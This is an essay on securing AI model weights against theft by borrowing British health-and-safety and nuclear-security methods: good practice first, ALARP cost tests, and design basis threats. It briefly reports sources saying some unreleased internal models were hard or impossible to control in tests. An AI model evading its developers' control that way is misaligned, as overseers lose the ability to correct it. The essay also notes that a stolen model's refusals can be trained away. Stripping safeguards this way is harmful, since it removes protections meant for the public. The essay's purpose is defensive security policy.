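# Relevant good practice as the baseline for securing AI model weights

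## Model weights and the rule of good practice first

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A developer that wants to keep them secret has to decide how much protection is enough. British safety regulators have long dealt with a similar question about accidents. They expect a firm to start with relevant good practice, meaning controls that a regulator recognises as normally enough to satisfy the law, and to weigh costs and benefits only for measures beyond it. The rule was not written for AI, so to apply it to model weights, someone has to decide which controls count as good practice.

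### What a thief would take

A large language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and predicts the next piece of text. The weights are, roughly, the multipliers. They start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions are good. Everything the model has learned to do, such as writing software or working through a proof, depends on their final values. Training a leading model can take months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, but the result is a set of files. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

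The thief would still need a program that does the arithmetic in the right order, and chips to run it on. Both are fairly easy to get. Groups that work with openly published models give such programs away, the thief can work out much of the model's design from the layout of the files, and anyone with money can rent a server big enough to run one copy. An unusual design would require some engineering work. Serving millions of customers would take a data centre, but a criminal group or an intelligence service doesn't need to do that.

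The developer also cannot supervise how a stolen copy is used. Ordinary users reach a secret model through the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse, block a request or close an account. A thief runs the copy on a server without these controls. Many models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, but those refusals are also stored in the weights, and a thief can remove them with a modest amount of further training. The theft leaves the original files in place, so the developer may not notice it, and nobody can recall the copy.

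This applies only to weights that a developer means to keep secret. Some companies publish theirs for anyone to download, and those weights don't need protection from theft.

Unreleased models make securing weights more important. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources described internal models far more powerful than the public ones. They said these models had proved difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

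Those sources are anonymous. The companies' on-the-record statements are milder but show the same habit of limiting release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered a company report on an unreleased model that did noticeably better on many internal tasks and was used heavily by staff for coding and generating data. OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

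Restrictions like these work only if nobody steals the weights. Someone who stole Astra's weights could run the model without being a trusted tester. The weights of a model in heavy daily use can't be kept offline, because they have to be loaded on running servers for anyone to use it. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. The spokesperson was talking about the company's responsibility for its own training and use of models, but the remark also applies to theft.

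### What "reasonably practicable" means

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Britain. Much of the law it enforces sets a goal and lets the duty-holder, the person or firm with the legal duty, choose how to meet it. For example, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Risk specialists call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". By analogy, the duty-holder for model weights would be the AI developer.

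ALARP does not mean zero risk. HSE accepts in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff, that harm will sometimes occur even when a firm has done everything required of it, and that only stopping the activity removes the risk entirely.

The test of what is "reasonably practicable" comes from Edwards v National Coal Board (1949). Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground road when part of its side fell and killed him. The side had no artificial support, and a hidden defect had weakened it. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, and the owner could escape liability only by proving that this had not been reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal held that the Board had not proved this.

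The court required an owner to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may decline a physically possible precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

The famous test did not settle the case. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that Lord Justice Asquith had too little evidence about either the risk or the sacrifice to weigh them. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) shows that the Board lost because its officials had never considered whether they could support this particular road, although more than half of the existing roads already had supports. That reasoning is closer to asking about good practice than to weighing risk against sacrifice.

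Regulators now weigh the sacrifice against the reduction in risk that a particular measure would bring. Put as a formula, a duty-holder may refuse a measure only if

**C ÷ B > D**

where C is the cost of the measure, B is the money value of the risk it removes, and D is the disproportion factor, the number of times cost may exceed benefit before refusal becomes legitimate. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis D is 1, and a measure that costs more than it yields fails. ALARP sets D higher, so a firm may have to pay for a measure that loses money on paper. The idea is not peculiar to mines and factories. Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, found that English judges who weigh costs in negligence cases often want a precaution taken unless it costs disproportionately more than it is worth.

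The benefit, B, is usually the reduction in the likelihood of an accident multiplied by the harm the accident would do. Suppose an accident would cause £500 million of harm, and a measure cuts its yearly chance from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The benefit is £500,000 a year. If the measure costs £2 million a year, C ÷ B is 4, so the firm may refuse it if the factor is 3 but must pay for it if the factor is 10.

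The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees Britain's nuclear sites, lets a firm include lost profit in C, as well as the price of equipment and training. It ignores whether the firm can afford the measure, and holds large and small firms to the same standard. These rules are in its October 2025 guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*. An AI developer could presumably include delay in C too. Anthropic told Mills that it had put off a recent model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, to allow for more security.

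The usual figures for D go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. ONR attributes them to John Locke, a former Director General of HSE:

| Who bears the risk | Disproportion factor |
|---|---|
| Workers | up to 3 |
| The public, where the risk is low | about 2 |
| The public, where the risk is high | about 10 |

These disproportion factors are rules of thumb. In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE says it has no algorithm for deciding when disproportion becomes gross, and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account. Inspectors judge case by case and allow a higher factor where the risk is greater. The theft of a very capable model could harm a great many people, which would support using the upper figure, although Locke was discussing a power station rather than model weights.

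Whether the disproportion must be "gross" is disputed. In Baker v Quantum Clothing (2011), a case about factory workers' hearing, the Supreme Court split three to two. O'Leary explains in *Factory fit* that the majority thought the sacrifice must be disproportionate to the risk but need not be grossly so, while the minority kept the older test of gross disproportion. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes the court's description of gross disproportion as "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Nail's law firm had pressed for a change, and in November 2025 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended changing the test to simply what is proportionate to the level of risk.

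Ministers accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in principle in March 2026, though Minhinick, in *Building our nuclear nation*, notes that they will pursue some by other means. On this recommendation, Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports a plan to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which suggests that the phrase will survive. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September. HSE is conducting its own review, and HSE (2025) describes its 2001 guidelines for inspectors as historical. The dispute is about how far D in the formula should exceed 1, and it does not affect the requirement to follow good practice.

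### Good practice comes first

In *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), HSE tells inspectors to expect relevant good practice "as a minimum", so an inspector seldom begins with the formula. HSE recognises a practice as good only if it meets certain conditions. Once HSE has recognised a practice, firms in the situation it covers should follow it. A firm may use another method if it can show that the risk ends up no greater, a rule known as equivalence. It may not use expense as a reason to do less, and HSE says a cost-benefit analysis cannot "be used to undermine existing standards and good practice".

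For many everyday hazards, following good practice is enough. Where a single event could harm many people and good practice does not fully cover the circumstances, the firm then looks for further measures that would reduce the risk. It must adopt each one unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

The order matters because the second step depends heavily on a guess about likelihood. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of losing its weights at 1 in 10,000, when a fair estimate would be 1 in 100. For a measure that would halve the chance, the low figure makes the calculated benefit a hundred times too small and the ratio of cost to benefit a hundred times too large. A factor of 10 cannot make up for an error of that size. HSE wants firms to test how much such assumptions affect the answer, but there is no long record of model weight thefts to test them against.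 If good practice comes first, an overly optimistic estimate can rule out only measures that go beyond it. For severe accidents, HSE likewise gives sound engineering and operational practice more weight than arguments about the probability of failure.

The rule's first step depends on good practice already existing. A new technology may have no relevant good practice, and HSE then tells firms to follow what exists as far as it applies and work out the rest from first principles. ONR likewise says that good practice is less helpful in novel circumstances and is usually only a starting point there. So even a well-chosen baseline would be only a minimum for AI developers, and they would still have to make the case for or against further measures.

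Following official guidance may not protect a firm that knows better, either. In the Baker case, the majority held that until the late 1980s an average employer could rely on a 1972 code of practice that recommended a 90-decibel noise limit. Two of the firms had known by the start of 1983 that noise below that limit would damage the hearing of a significant minority of their workers. The court allowed them two years to act and held them in breach of their common-law duty from 1985, five years before the average employer. O'Leary objects that this treats a firm that investigates more harshly than one that does nothing. An AI developer is rather like those two firms, since it tests its own unreleased models and knows better than any outsider what a thief would get.

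No known law applies HSE's British safety rule to model weights, so using it here means borrowing the method without the legal force it has in a factory or a mine. Even in British safety regulation, ONR describes relevant good practice as a concept of regulatory policy with no legal basis of its own. The duty comes from statute, and the courts ultimately decide whether a firm has met it. ONR adds that the concept can be relevant to security duties that set a goal and leave the means open, so there is some precedent for extending it from safety to security. The candidates for the baseline are the five security levels of the American research institute RAND, the catalogue of controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as SP 800-53, the rules under which governments accredit systems for classified information, a draft standard for SL5 (the highest of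 RAND's levels), and AI developers' own security commitments.

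## What HSE accepts as relevant good practice

Whether any of these candidates could serve as the baseline depends on what British regulators mean by relevant good practice. HSE defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that it has "judged and recognised" as satisfying the law when a firm applies them appropriately to a relevant case.

HSE's new guidance on engineered stone is an example. Workers cut this material into kitchen worktops. *Work Right* (2026), an HSE bulletin from May, warns that it can contain very high levels of silica, whose dust causes incurable lung disease. Dry cutting can expose workers to five to ten times more of the dust than wet cutting, according to HSE, and low-silica stone of equivalent quality is available. Inspectors plan more than 1,000 visits to workshops within a year. A workshop that still cuts dry has to explain why it isn't following the guidance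 before it turns to estimates of how many of its workers will fall ill and what a water supply would cost.

### "Practice", "good" and "relevant"

ONR's October 2025 guide for inspectors explains each word of "relevant good practice" separately. "Practice" covers physical measures such as equipment design, administrative measures such as training and maintenance schedules, and also methods of analysis, design principles and risk targets. A baseline for model weights could therefore include how a developer vets its staff or assesses its risks, as well as the locks and software it installs.

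A practice is "good" if a firm that applies it should reduce the risk to as low as reasonably practicable. ONR distinguishes this from best practice, which may be the highest standard of control but is more than the law requires. Inspectors should not normally consider best practice.

Some employers adopt stricter controls than good practice requires, perhaps because they want to be the best in their field or have made an agreement with their workforce. HSE warns its staff that this does not make those controls reasonably practicable for everyone else, and that inspectors should not enforce them until HSE has evaluated and recognised them. An employer that has exceeded the recognised standard may drop back to it. By the same reasoning, one AI developer's unusually strict security would not automatically become the minimum for others.

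ONR calls the word "relevant" crucial, and a dispute over a reactor design shows why. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, written by the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, describes ONR's assessment of Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. The design put the spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is standard for this type of reactor. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre lift limit at Sizewell B as relevant good practice, although the two designs were fundamentally different. One alternative was a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure, which would have meant redesigning almost the whole site. The Taskforce judged the alternatives grossly disproportionate and, in some cases, more dangerous than the original. ONR eventually accepted the original design after a long and expensive argument.

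Relevance also depends on the legal requirement a practice is meant to meet. ONR insists that anyone who relies on good practice be clear about that requirement, because a control can be good enough for one goal and inadequate for another. British safety law sets no such requirement for model weights, so anyone borrowing the method would have to supply a goal, such as keeping the weights from a criminal group or from an intelligence service, before calling any set of controls good enough.

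### Where good practice comes from

ONR lists the main sources in order of the weight they would probably carry in court:

| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Approved codes of practice | The code for the Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017 |
| Regulators' published guidance | HSE guidance, ONR's guides for inspectors |
| Other written sources | Guidance from other government departments, national and international standards, guidance from trade bodies and professional institutes |
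| Unwritten sources | Well-established practice across an industry |

Only the approved codes have a special legal status. HSE explains that if prosecutors prove a firm did not follow the relevant part of a code, the court will find the firm at fault unless it can show that it complied with the law another way. A firm that did follow the code has done enough to comply with the law on the specific matters the code covers.

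Material lower in the table counts as relevant good practice only if a regulator recognises it. For example, the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA) presents its *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) as current good practice for the pipeline industry within a defined scope, and adds that it does not override an operator's own judgement. HSE may recognise such guidance, but an industry cannot make something good practice just by publishing it. Where industry guidance differs from ONR's view, ONR's policy is to record the difference where possible and try to bring the two into line. Unwritten custom carries even less weight, and a court can find that a whole industry's custom is inadequate.

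HSE says it determines what counts as relevant good practice through discussion that aims at consensus. This may involve employers, trade unions, trade associations, other government departments, safety professionals and suppliers.

A firm might also assemble a baseline from parts of several standards. ONR discourages this where one authoritative standard covers the whole subject, but accepts that a combination is sometimes warranted if the overall result meets the legal test. This matters for model weights because none of the candidates is an approved code or a British safety regulator's guidance. The highest-ranked would fall in the third row of the table, and a developer might well want to combine them.

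### HSE's conditions

Before it recognises a practice, HSE has to be satisfied that the practice is "correctly formulated", and it sets out what this means in paragraph 3.9 of its 2003 text. The definitions earlier in that text add who must do the recognising and why good practice changes. The list below is a condensation of both passages, and the numbering is not HSE's own:

1. Someone other than the duty-holder has recognised the practice.
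2. Its scope is clear, including the circumstances in which it is relevant.
3. Those who set it have already weighed risk, cost and technical feasibility.
4. It relies on removing the hazard and on engineering before it relies on procedures.
5. It is specific enough for a firm to know what to do.
6. Someone keeps it current.

Outside recognition is currently the most contested of these in the nuclear industry. The Taskforce wants duty-holders, rather than regulators, to identify which good practice applies to them, and to look for it in other high-hazard industries too. Ministers agreed, and ONR is to make this expectation clear in revised guidance due in December 2026, according to the UK government's official response to the Taskforce, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026).

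The Taskforce lets a firm "identify" good practice but expects regulators to keep challenging its choice, in proportion to the risk. If the firm had the final say, the condition would be empty, since any firm could declare its existing controls to be good practice. ONR's October 2025 guide likewise allows a duty-holder to form its own view but leaves the determination to regulators and, ultimately, the courts.

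The most important part of HSE's rule is the weighing of risk against cost. HSE considers the risk to any one individual, the risk of harming many people at once, and wider public concern. It weighs these against the sacrifice that the controls require, and asks whether the controls are technically feasible and how much they reduce the risk. Because this weighing has already been done, a firm does not have to repeat it. If nobody has estimated what a list of security controls costs or how much it helps, the list may still be excellent advice, but there is less reason to forbid a developer from arguing that the controls cost too much.

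HSE prefers removing a hazard to controlling it, and prefers engineered controls to those that depend on people's behaviour. In ONR's example of a flammable hydraulic fluid, the best option is to switch to a fluid that doesn't burn, and the next best is to keep less of the flammable one. Controlling the danger comes after that, with robust engineered protection ahead of administrative rules. In the stone workshop, low-silica material comes before wet cutting, and both come before a face mask. A procedure or a mask protects people only if they use it properly every time. For model weights, the equivalent would be to keep fewer copies and build systems that cannot send the files out, before relying on a rule against copying them.

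HSE accepts an unwritten practice as relevant good practice if an industry has defined and established it well enough for a firm to follow.

Good practice can go out of date when new technology offers better control, a control becomes cheaper, or researchers learn that a hazard is worse than they thought. HSE will also accept looser controls if sound evidence shows that a hazard is much less serious than people had believed, provided that the risk is still as low as reasonably practicable.

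HSE is revising its guidelines for inspectors, so the wording of paragraph 3.9 may change. Most of the paragraph's substance also appears in ONR's 2025 guide, so it is a reasonable test to borrow.

### From good practice to further measures

HSE sets out a five-step procedure for complex or high-hazard work. At a site that stores chlorine, for example, the operator first reviews how the gas could escape and its arrangements for preventing, controlling and limiting a release. It then identifies the relevant good practice and complies with it as far as it applies. Next, it asks whether other measures would reduce the risk further. Finally, it works out which of those measures are reasonably practicable and implements them.

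A firm can argue about cost only at the last step. The step before it is meant to be an open-ended search for further measures, and a firm that skips this search has not followed the procedure, even if it has complied carefully with the standard. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn circular on sites where a major chemical accident is possible, summarised the last two steps as questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" ONR still asks almost the same questions.

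**Equivalence.** A firm that prefers another method has to show that the risk ends up no greater. Suppose the stone workshop wants to keep cutting dry and install an extractor instead. On HSE's figures, the extractor would have to remove roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the dust from dry cutting to match wet cutting, and the workshop, rather than the inspector, would have to prove that it did. A developer that departs from a security baseline would find equivalence much harder to show, because nobody can measure the yearly chance of a theft the way an inspector can measure dust.

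**New and existing plant.** A new installation should meet current good practice from the start, and its designers should then look for further improvements. The operator of an existing installation must compare it with current good practice and close the gaps so far as is reasonably practicable, which makes cost relevant. HSE accepts that it may not be reasonable to fit an old plant with everything it would expect of a new one, but it then looks for partial solutions or alternative measures.

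Pipeline operators had pressed for such an allowance. In October 2004 comments included in a UKOPA document (2025), they objected to the unqualified statement that a firm cannot use cost-benefit analysis to argue against good practice. They wrote that applying current good practice to older plant may be impossible or impracticable, and that it would be more reasonable to analyse the gap between the two. HSE had already taken much the same view in its 2003 text.

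ONR limits the allowance. An operator may argue that an ageing facility will close too soon to justify an upgrade, but ONR expects the closing date to be irrevocable and typically no more than ten years away. If ONR judges the risk intolerable, it expects the operator to stop, unless there is no safer alternative. An AI developer could make a similar case for a data centre it is about to retire, but would struggle to make it for one it has not yet built.

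Meeting good practice may not be enough where a single event could harm many people or where the technology is new. Good practice can also exist for each of several hazards but not for their combination.

The gap can be large even in old industries. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, another withdrawn circular, told inspectors of hazardous installations that most guidance for onshore industries did not deal adequately with risks to the public. An operator could follow every standard for protecting its workers and still do too little to protect the people who live next to the site.

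The circular on chemical accidents tied the amount of further work to the level of risk. If the risk was low enough to be "broadly acceptable", an operator could rely on relevant, up-to-date codes and standards. In the middle range, it had to make a case specific to its site, in more depth the higher the risk. Above that range, it had to act almost regardless of cost. Where good practice is missing, ONR now expects a firm to document the options it considered, including partial measures and combinations, and to start from the safest one.

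HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* describes the regulator's detailed guidance on ALARP as meant for work so unusual that good practice is not yet established, or work that carries a risk of disaster. Protecting the weights of a very capable model could fit both descriptions.

### Why a firm's own sums do not override the baseline

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) starts from the requirement that controls must at least achieve the standard of relevant good practice, "irrespective of specific risk estimates", which a cost-benefit analysis depends on. The withdrawn circular for hazardous installations explains that a firm following good practice need not produce these estimates, because whoever established the practice had already considered the risk, cost and feasibility. The firm has to show only that the practice is relevant and up to date. By the same logic, a firm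 that uses its own calculations to justify doing less than good practice is reopening a question that the regulator has already settled after consulting employers, unions and others.

Those figures may also be badly wrong. Even for industrial accidents, the same circular put the uncertainty in the expected frequency at a factor of ten or more, which is at least as large as the highest disproportion factor in common use.

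HSE recommends cost-benefit analysis where good practice does not exist, is out of date or fits the circumstances poorly. The analysis can also help a firm choose between further measures. ONR also allows a firm to use it to support an alternative to good practice, if the firm can show that the alternative is equivalent or better. Neither regulator accepts cost-benefit analysis as the only argument.

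The calculation also leaves out a firm's ability to pay, because a £2 million measure costs the same whether the firm is rich or poor. If ability to pay counted, people living near a struggling company would be entitled to less protection than people living near a profitable one. ONR does accept that difficulty in prioritising work, or in finding the means to do it, can sometimes count towards the "time" or "trouble" of a measure. A small AI company might therefore argue for a longer timetable, but its size would not entitle it to a lower standard.

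### The case for a baseline, and the case against

The most practical argument for putting good practice first is that it saves firms from repeating the same analysis. Thousands of firms face similar hazards, and few could estimate the probability of a rare accident well. The Taskforce, which is critical of how the nuclear industry uses good practice, agrees that it is particularly useful for lower-hazard firms, because it lets them show they have complied without a detailed safety case. HSE adds that inspectors who work from recognised practice reach more consistent decisions at lower cost, and that recognised standards give designers and manufacturers a target.

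The saving can extend to high-hazard work. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles drawn up with regulators and the nuclear industry, allows a firm to rely on definitive good practice that others have already applied and had accepted, without new studies from first principles. The practice must be relevant to the firm's circumstances. The principles also encourage firms and regulators to agree at the start of a project on what the good practice is likely to be, which would help avoid disputes like the one over the boiling water reactor.

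Good practice can lag behind the best available controls, because a regulator has to notice a better control, consult on it and recognise it. Until then, a firm can point to the old standard. HSE says the duty to reduce risk continues in the meantime, so firms should review from time to time what new controls are available and adopt those whose cost is not grossly disproportionate. UKOPA likewise tells pipeline operators to take up proven new techniques without waiting for the next edition of its guide. This only partly solves the problem, because HSE also tells inspectors not to enforce a stricter practice until HSE has recognised it. In the interval, improvement depends largely on firms looking for better controls without pressure from inspectors. The faster a hazard changes, the more risk reduction depends on these searches rather than on a published baseline.

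The Taskforce's main complaint is waste. It found that firms and regulators treat good practice as mandatory requirements, and that some in the industry call it "regulatory" good practice. The latest plant design then becomes the standard for the next one, and requirements rise with no clear link to increased risk. The Taskforce argues that this raises costs, stifles innovation and discourages new technology.

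HSE and ONR have already answered most of this in their guidance. HSE lists as fallacies the ideas that ALARP means continually raising standards and that it entitles inspectors to insist on every possible control. "Good" means good enough, and equivalence lets a firm substitute a cheaper measure that works as well. But the Taskforce is describing how people behave even with this guidance available. Firms often believe that adding a control takes less effort than arguing with the regulator, and some newcomers fear that pushing back will harm their reputation. Yet pushing back can be worthwhile. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility.

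ONR is trying to stop a similar ratchet in its numerical targets. In July, ONR (2026) proposed replacing its "basic safety objectives", which firms had come to treat as goals, with levels that inspectors would use to decide where to focus. For people outside a nuclear site, the figure would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts of radiation a year, compared with the 2.7 or so that the average person in Britain receives from all sources. Once a site met the new level, inspectors would not be expected to seek further improvements. A baseline for model weights could have a similar stopping point, though someone would have to decide what level of theft risk was low enough.

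Equivalence does not help a firm that considers the recognised control poor value and believes nothing cheaper works as well. Such a firm can argue that the practice is not relevant to its circumstances, or try to persuade the regulator to change it. Failing that, because good practice has no legal force of its own, the firm can try to prove in court that the missing measure was grossly disproportionate. It would be arguing against the regulator's view of what was reasonably practicable, which ONR expects a court to find persuasive. If the practice came from an approved code, the firm would also have to prove that it had complied with the law in some other way.

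So the baseline has practical force because a statutory duty backs it and a regulator can prosecute. Under HSE's rule, an AI developer in Britain that ignored a baseline for model weights would face neither that duty nor the threat of prosecution. The pressure would have to come from something else, such as a contract, a condition of government funding or a new law.

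## Applying the rule to deliberate theft

HSE's rule was developed for hazards such as roof falls, chemical leaks and stone dust, whereas a thief tries to get past the controls. British nuclear security is the closest precedent, because ONR regulates the same sites against both accidents and attacks and treats the two differently. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) describes a framework for weighing safety risks that does not cover security. ONR's reason is that an "intelligent adversary" acts in a deliberate, planned way, which makes the risk much harder to quantify than the risk of many accidents.

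For security, ONR uses a qualitative approach. It considers the government's current assessment of the threat, how attractive and vulnerable each target is, what kind of material and facility is involved, and how much harm a successful attack could do.

### Why an attacker upsets the sums

Suppose a developer could lose its weights through a stolen password, a bribed employee or a tampered server. If these were accidents, each with a 1 in 100 chance per year, the total risk would be about 3 in 100, and closing one route would remove about a third of it. But a thief who finds one route closed will try another. If the others are no harder, closing one achieves almost nothing, whereas closing the last open route may remove nearly all the risk.

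The benefit of a measure depends on what else the developer has done. A firm that tested each measure separately against HSE's formula could reject them all as poor value, even if the whole set was well worth buying. This supports having a baseline, because whoever sets it can weigh the controls together. ONR's *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2022) likewise tells inspectors to put the overall balance of security ahead of satisfying each principle. Firms should show that they don't depend too heavily on a few features.

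Backup protection is also less reliable against an attacker. If two independent safety devices each fail once in 100 demands, both will fail together about once in 10,000, but an attacker with an administrator's password might switch off both. ONR therefore wants layers of different kinds, such as barriers, alarms and checks on staff. It calls insiders one of the most serious threats to the industry, since they already have access.

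### The legal duty is not ALARP

The law sets different standards for safety and security:

| What the firm must protect | Legal duty |
|---|---|
| Workers and the public, from accidents | Reduce the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" |
| A civil nuclear site, from attack | Have a plan "to ensure the security" of the site, get ONR's approval and comply with it |
| Sensitive nuclear information held elsewhere | Maintain the arrangements "necessary for the purpose of minimising the risk" of loss, theft or disclosure |

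Both security duties come from *The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003*, and neither has the qualification "so far as is reasonably practicable". The duty to protect sensitive information is the closest to a duty to protect model weights. In the original regulations, the words "reasonably practicable" appeared in that duty only in the rule on when a firm could report an incident orally before confirming it in writing. The duty now also covers uranium enrichment equipment and software, according to ONR's *Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* (2022), a guide for inspectors.

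Taken literally, "minimising" is stricter than ALARP because it makes no allowance for cost. In practice, ONR expects firms to manage risks in proportion to the consequences of an attack, which it calls a graded approach. Cost still matters, but ONR has no disproportion factor for security and gives firms less room to use cost as a reason for doing less. For example, inspectors should not accept an ageing facility's short remaining life as a reason for missing a proportionate security outcome, and the operator may have to add other measures to compensate.

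ONR says that relevant good practice can be useful for security duties that set a goal, but that its guide to ALARP does not apply to duties without the "reasonably practicable" qualification. Nuclear security is therefore a precedent for applying the first step of HSE's rule, relevant good practice, to model weights, but not the second, the test of gross disproportion.

ONR recognises several security standards as good practice. ONR's *Effective cyber and information risk management* (2024) gives two examples: NIST's Risk Management Framework, an American procedure for choosing and checking controls, and ISO/IEC 27005, an international standard on managing information security risks. ONR's *Managing Changes to Security Standards, Procedures and Arrangements* (2023) adds the British government's own security standard, which covers staff and buildings as well as computers. None of the three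 was written specifically for nuclear sites, and one comes from a foreign government, so a baseline for model weights would not have to be British or come from the AI industry. But all three are mainly about how to manage security, so a firm could follow them and still choose controls that are too weak for the attacker it faces.

### How ONR decides that security is good enough

ONR used to prescribe security measures in detail. In 2017 it moved to setting outcomes and letting firms decide how to achieve them, because firms had become much better at managing security. A regulator for AI developers might likewise have to start with detailed rules.

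Under the current principles, a firm first works out what an attacker might want. It categorises its nuclear material by quantity and form, identifies areas where sabotage could release radiation, and considers what could happen if sensitive information leaked. The category determines the security outcome the firm must achieve. For each outcome, ONR also describes an "indicative posture" (routine, robust or fortified), meaning the typical qualities of a system that could achieve it. A firm may use a different design if it can show that the design achieves the outcome.

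The firm then writes a security plan that supports each claim with an argument and evidence. It might claim that nobody can reach a store undetected, argue that sensors cover every approach, and provide the results of tests on those sensors. The firm also has to look for weaknesses, using methods such as tabletop exercises, computer simulations or mock attacks. ONR examines a sample of the plan and may inspect the site to check that the plan is accurate.

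Under *The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003*, ONR can approve the plan as it stands or require amendments. The firm must then follow the plan and report any theft, attempted theft or unauthorised access to sensitive information within 24 hours. ONR can also order a firm to adopt particular measures. Breaking these rules is a criminal offence.

Good practice is part of what inspectors look for. A firm should state in its plan where it departs from good practice and justify the alternative, much as firms do under HSE's rule of equivalence. But the firm must also show that it has achieved the required outcome.

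HSE's preference for removing hazards is easy to apply to theft. ONR wants firms to keep no more nuclear material or sensitive information than they need, then to put what they keep into a form less useful to a thief. Its examples are turning highly radioactive waste into glass and encrypting stored data. An AI developer could similarly encrypt its weights in storage.

ONR's *Guide for smaller dutyholders to the application of the Security Assessment Principles* (2025) includes sets of questions, based on relevant good practice, that a smaller firm can use to build its plan. ONR warns that the questions are not a template and that following them does not guarantee approval. A simple site might list the functions its storage area needs, such as detecting and delaying intruders, and record whether each one meets the routine posture. The firm then puts any significant gaps into a schedule of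 improvements and uses temporary measures until it closes them.

A "small" firm in this guide is typically one that holds only the lowest category of nuclear material. By analogy, a start-up with 30 employees would not qualify for the simpler treatment if it held the weights of a very capable model.

### The design basis threat

All of this depends on knowing which attackers a site should be able to withstand. The government sets this out in a design basis threat, an official description of the possible attackers and their capabilities. It draws on work by the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre and other government bodies, and covers insiders as well as outsiders. ONR's guide for smaller firms gives as examples a lone terrorist and an organised criminal gang that attacks computers. Firms design and test their protection against the attackers described in the design basis threat.

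The design basis threat takes the place of accident frequencies. A safety analyst might estimate that a pipe will burst once in 10,000 years and then work out the consequences. In ONR's *Security modelling and simulation software to support risk decision-making* (2024), an expert panel assumed that the design basis threat has "a probability factor of 1". Under that assumption, the attack is certain, and the analyst only has to determine whether the protection will hold.

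Numbers can still help answer that. The panel was considering software that simulates attacks using figures such as how well a sensor detects intruders, how long a barrier delays them and how fast guards can move over different surfaces. If an alarm sounds when intruders are still seven minutes from their target, and guards need five minutes to reach it, the guards should get there first. A firm can measure these times without knowing how often anyone will attack. The panel thought the software could supplement existing methods, but warned that its results depend on the quality of the data and the competence of the users.

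The same approach could work for model weights. Suppose a developer limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold a two-terabyte model to 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who copies the files over that connection needs 200 days, which gives the developer time to notice. The thief might compress the files or physically remove a drive instead, so the developer would have to test those methods too.

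The assumption that an attack will happen is meant for designing protection and should not be used as a yearly probability in HSE's cost-benefit formula. Suppose a theft would do £500 million of harm, and a measure cuts the attacker's chance of success from 40 to 20 per cent. If one attack were certain every year, the measure would be worth £100 million a year, which would justify almost any expense. To calculate a realistic yearly benefit, the developer needs to know how often such attacks occur.

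Nuclear security has a workable way to handle the lack of reliable base rates, but it still requires judgement about likelihood, because someone has to decide which attackers are credible enough to include. ONR also expects firms to have a way of measuring how likely a cyber attack is to cause harm. The sample table in ONR's guide for smaller firms rates each combination of attacker and target from "very low" to "moderate", which helps a firm set priorities.

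These judgements can easily be too optimistic. ONR's *Security Decision Making* (2025) calls for decisions under uncertainty to be "demonstrably conservative" and warns against underestimating an attacker or believing that "it could never happen here". But too much pessimism can also distort spending decisions, so ONR expects a plan to identify both its optimistic and cautious assumptions.

Firms must also prepare for attacks more severe than the design basis threat and try to limit the consequences. Limiting the consequences is less helpful for model weights, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. If the design basis threat left out a capable attacker, a developer could do little once that attacker had stolen the weights.

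A baseline for model weights would similarly need to specify which attackers to defend against. It could use RAND's classes of attacker, although RAND, as a research institute, cannot require anyone to plan against them.

### A baseline that attackers can read

Attackers can read a published security standard to learn what protection to expect and look for what it leaves out, whereas publishing a safety standard does not make the hazard worse.

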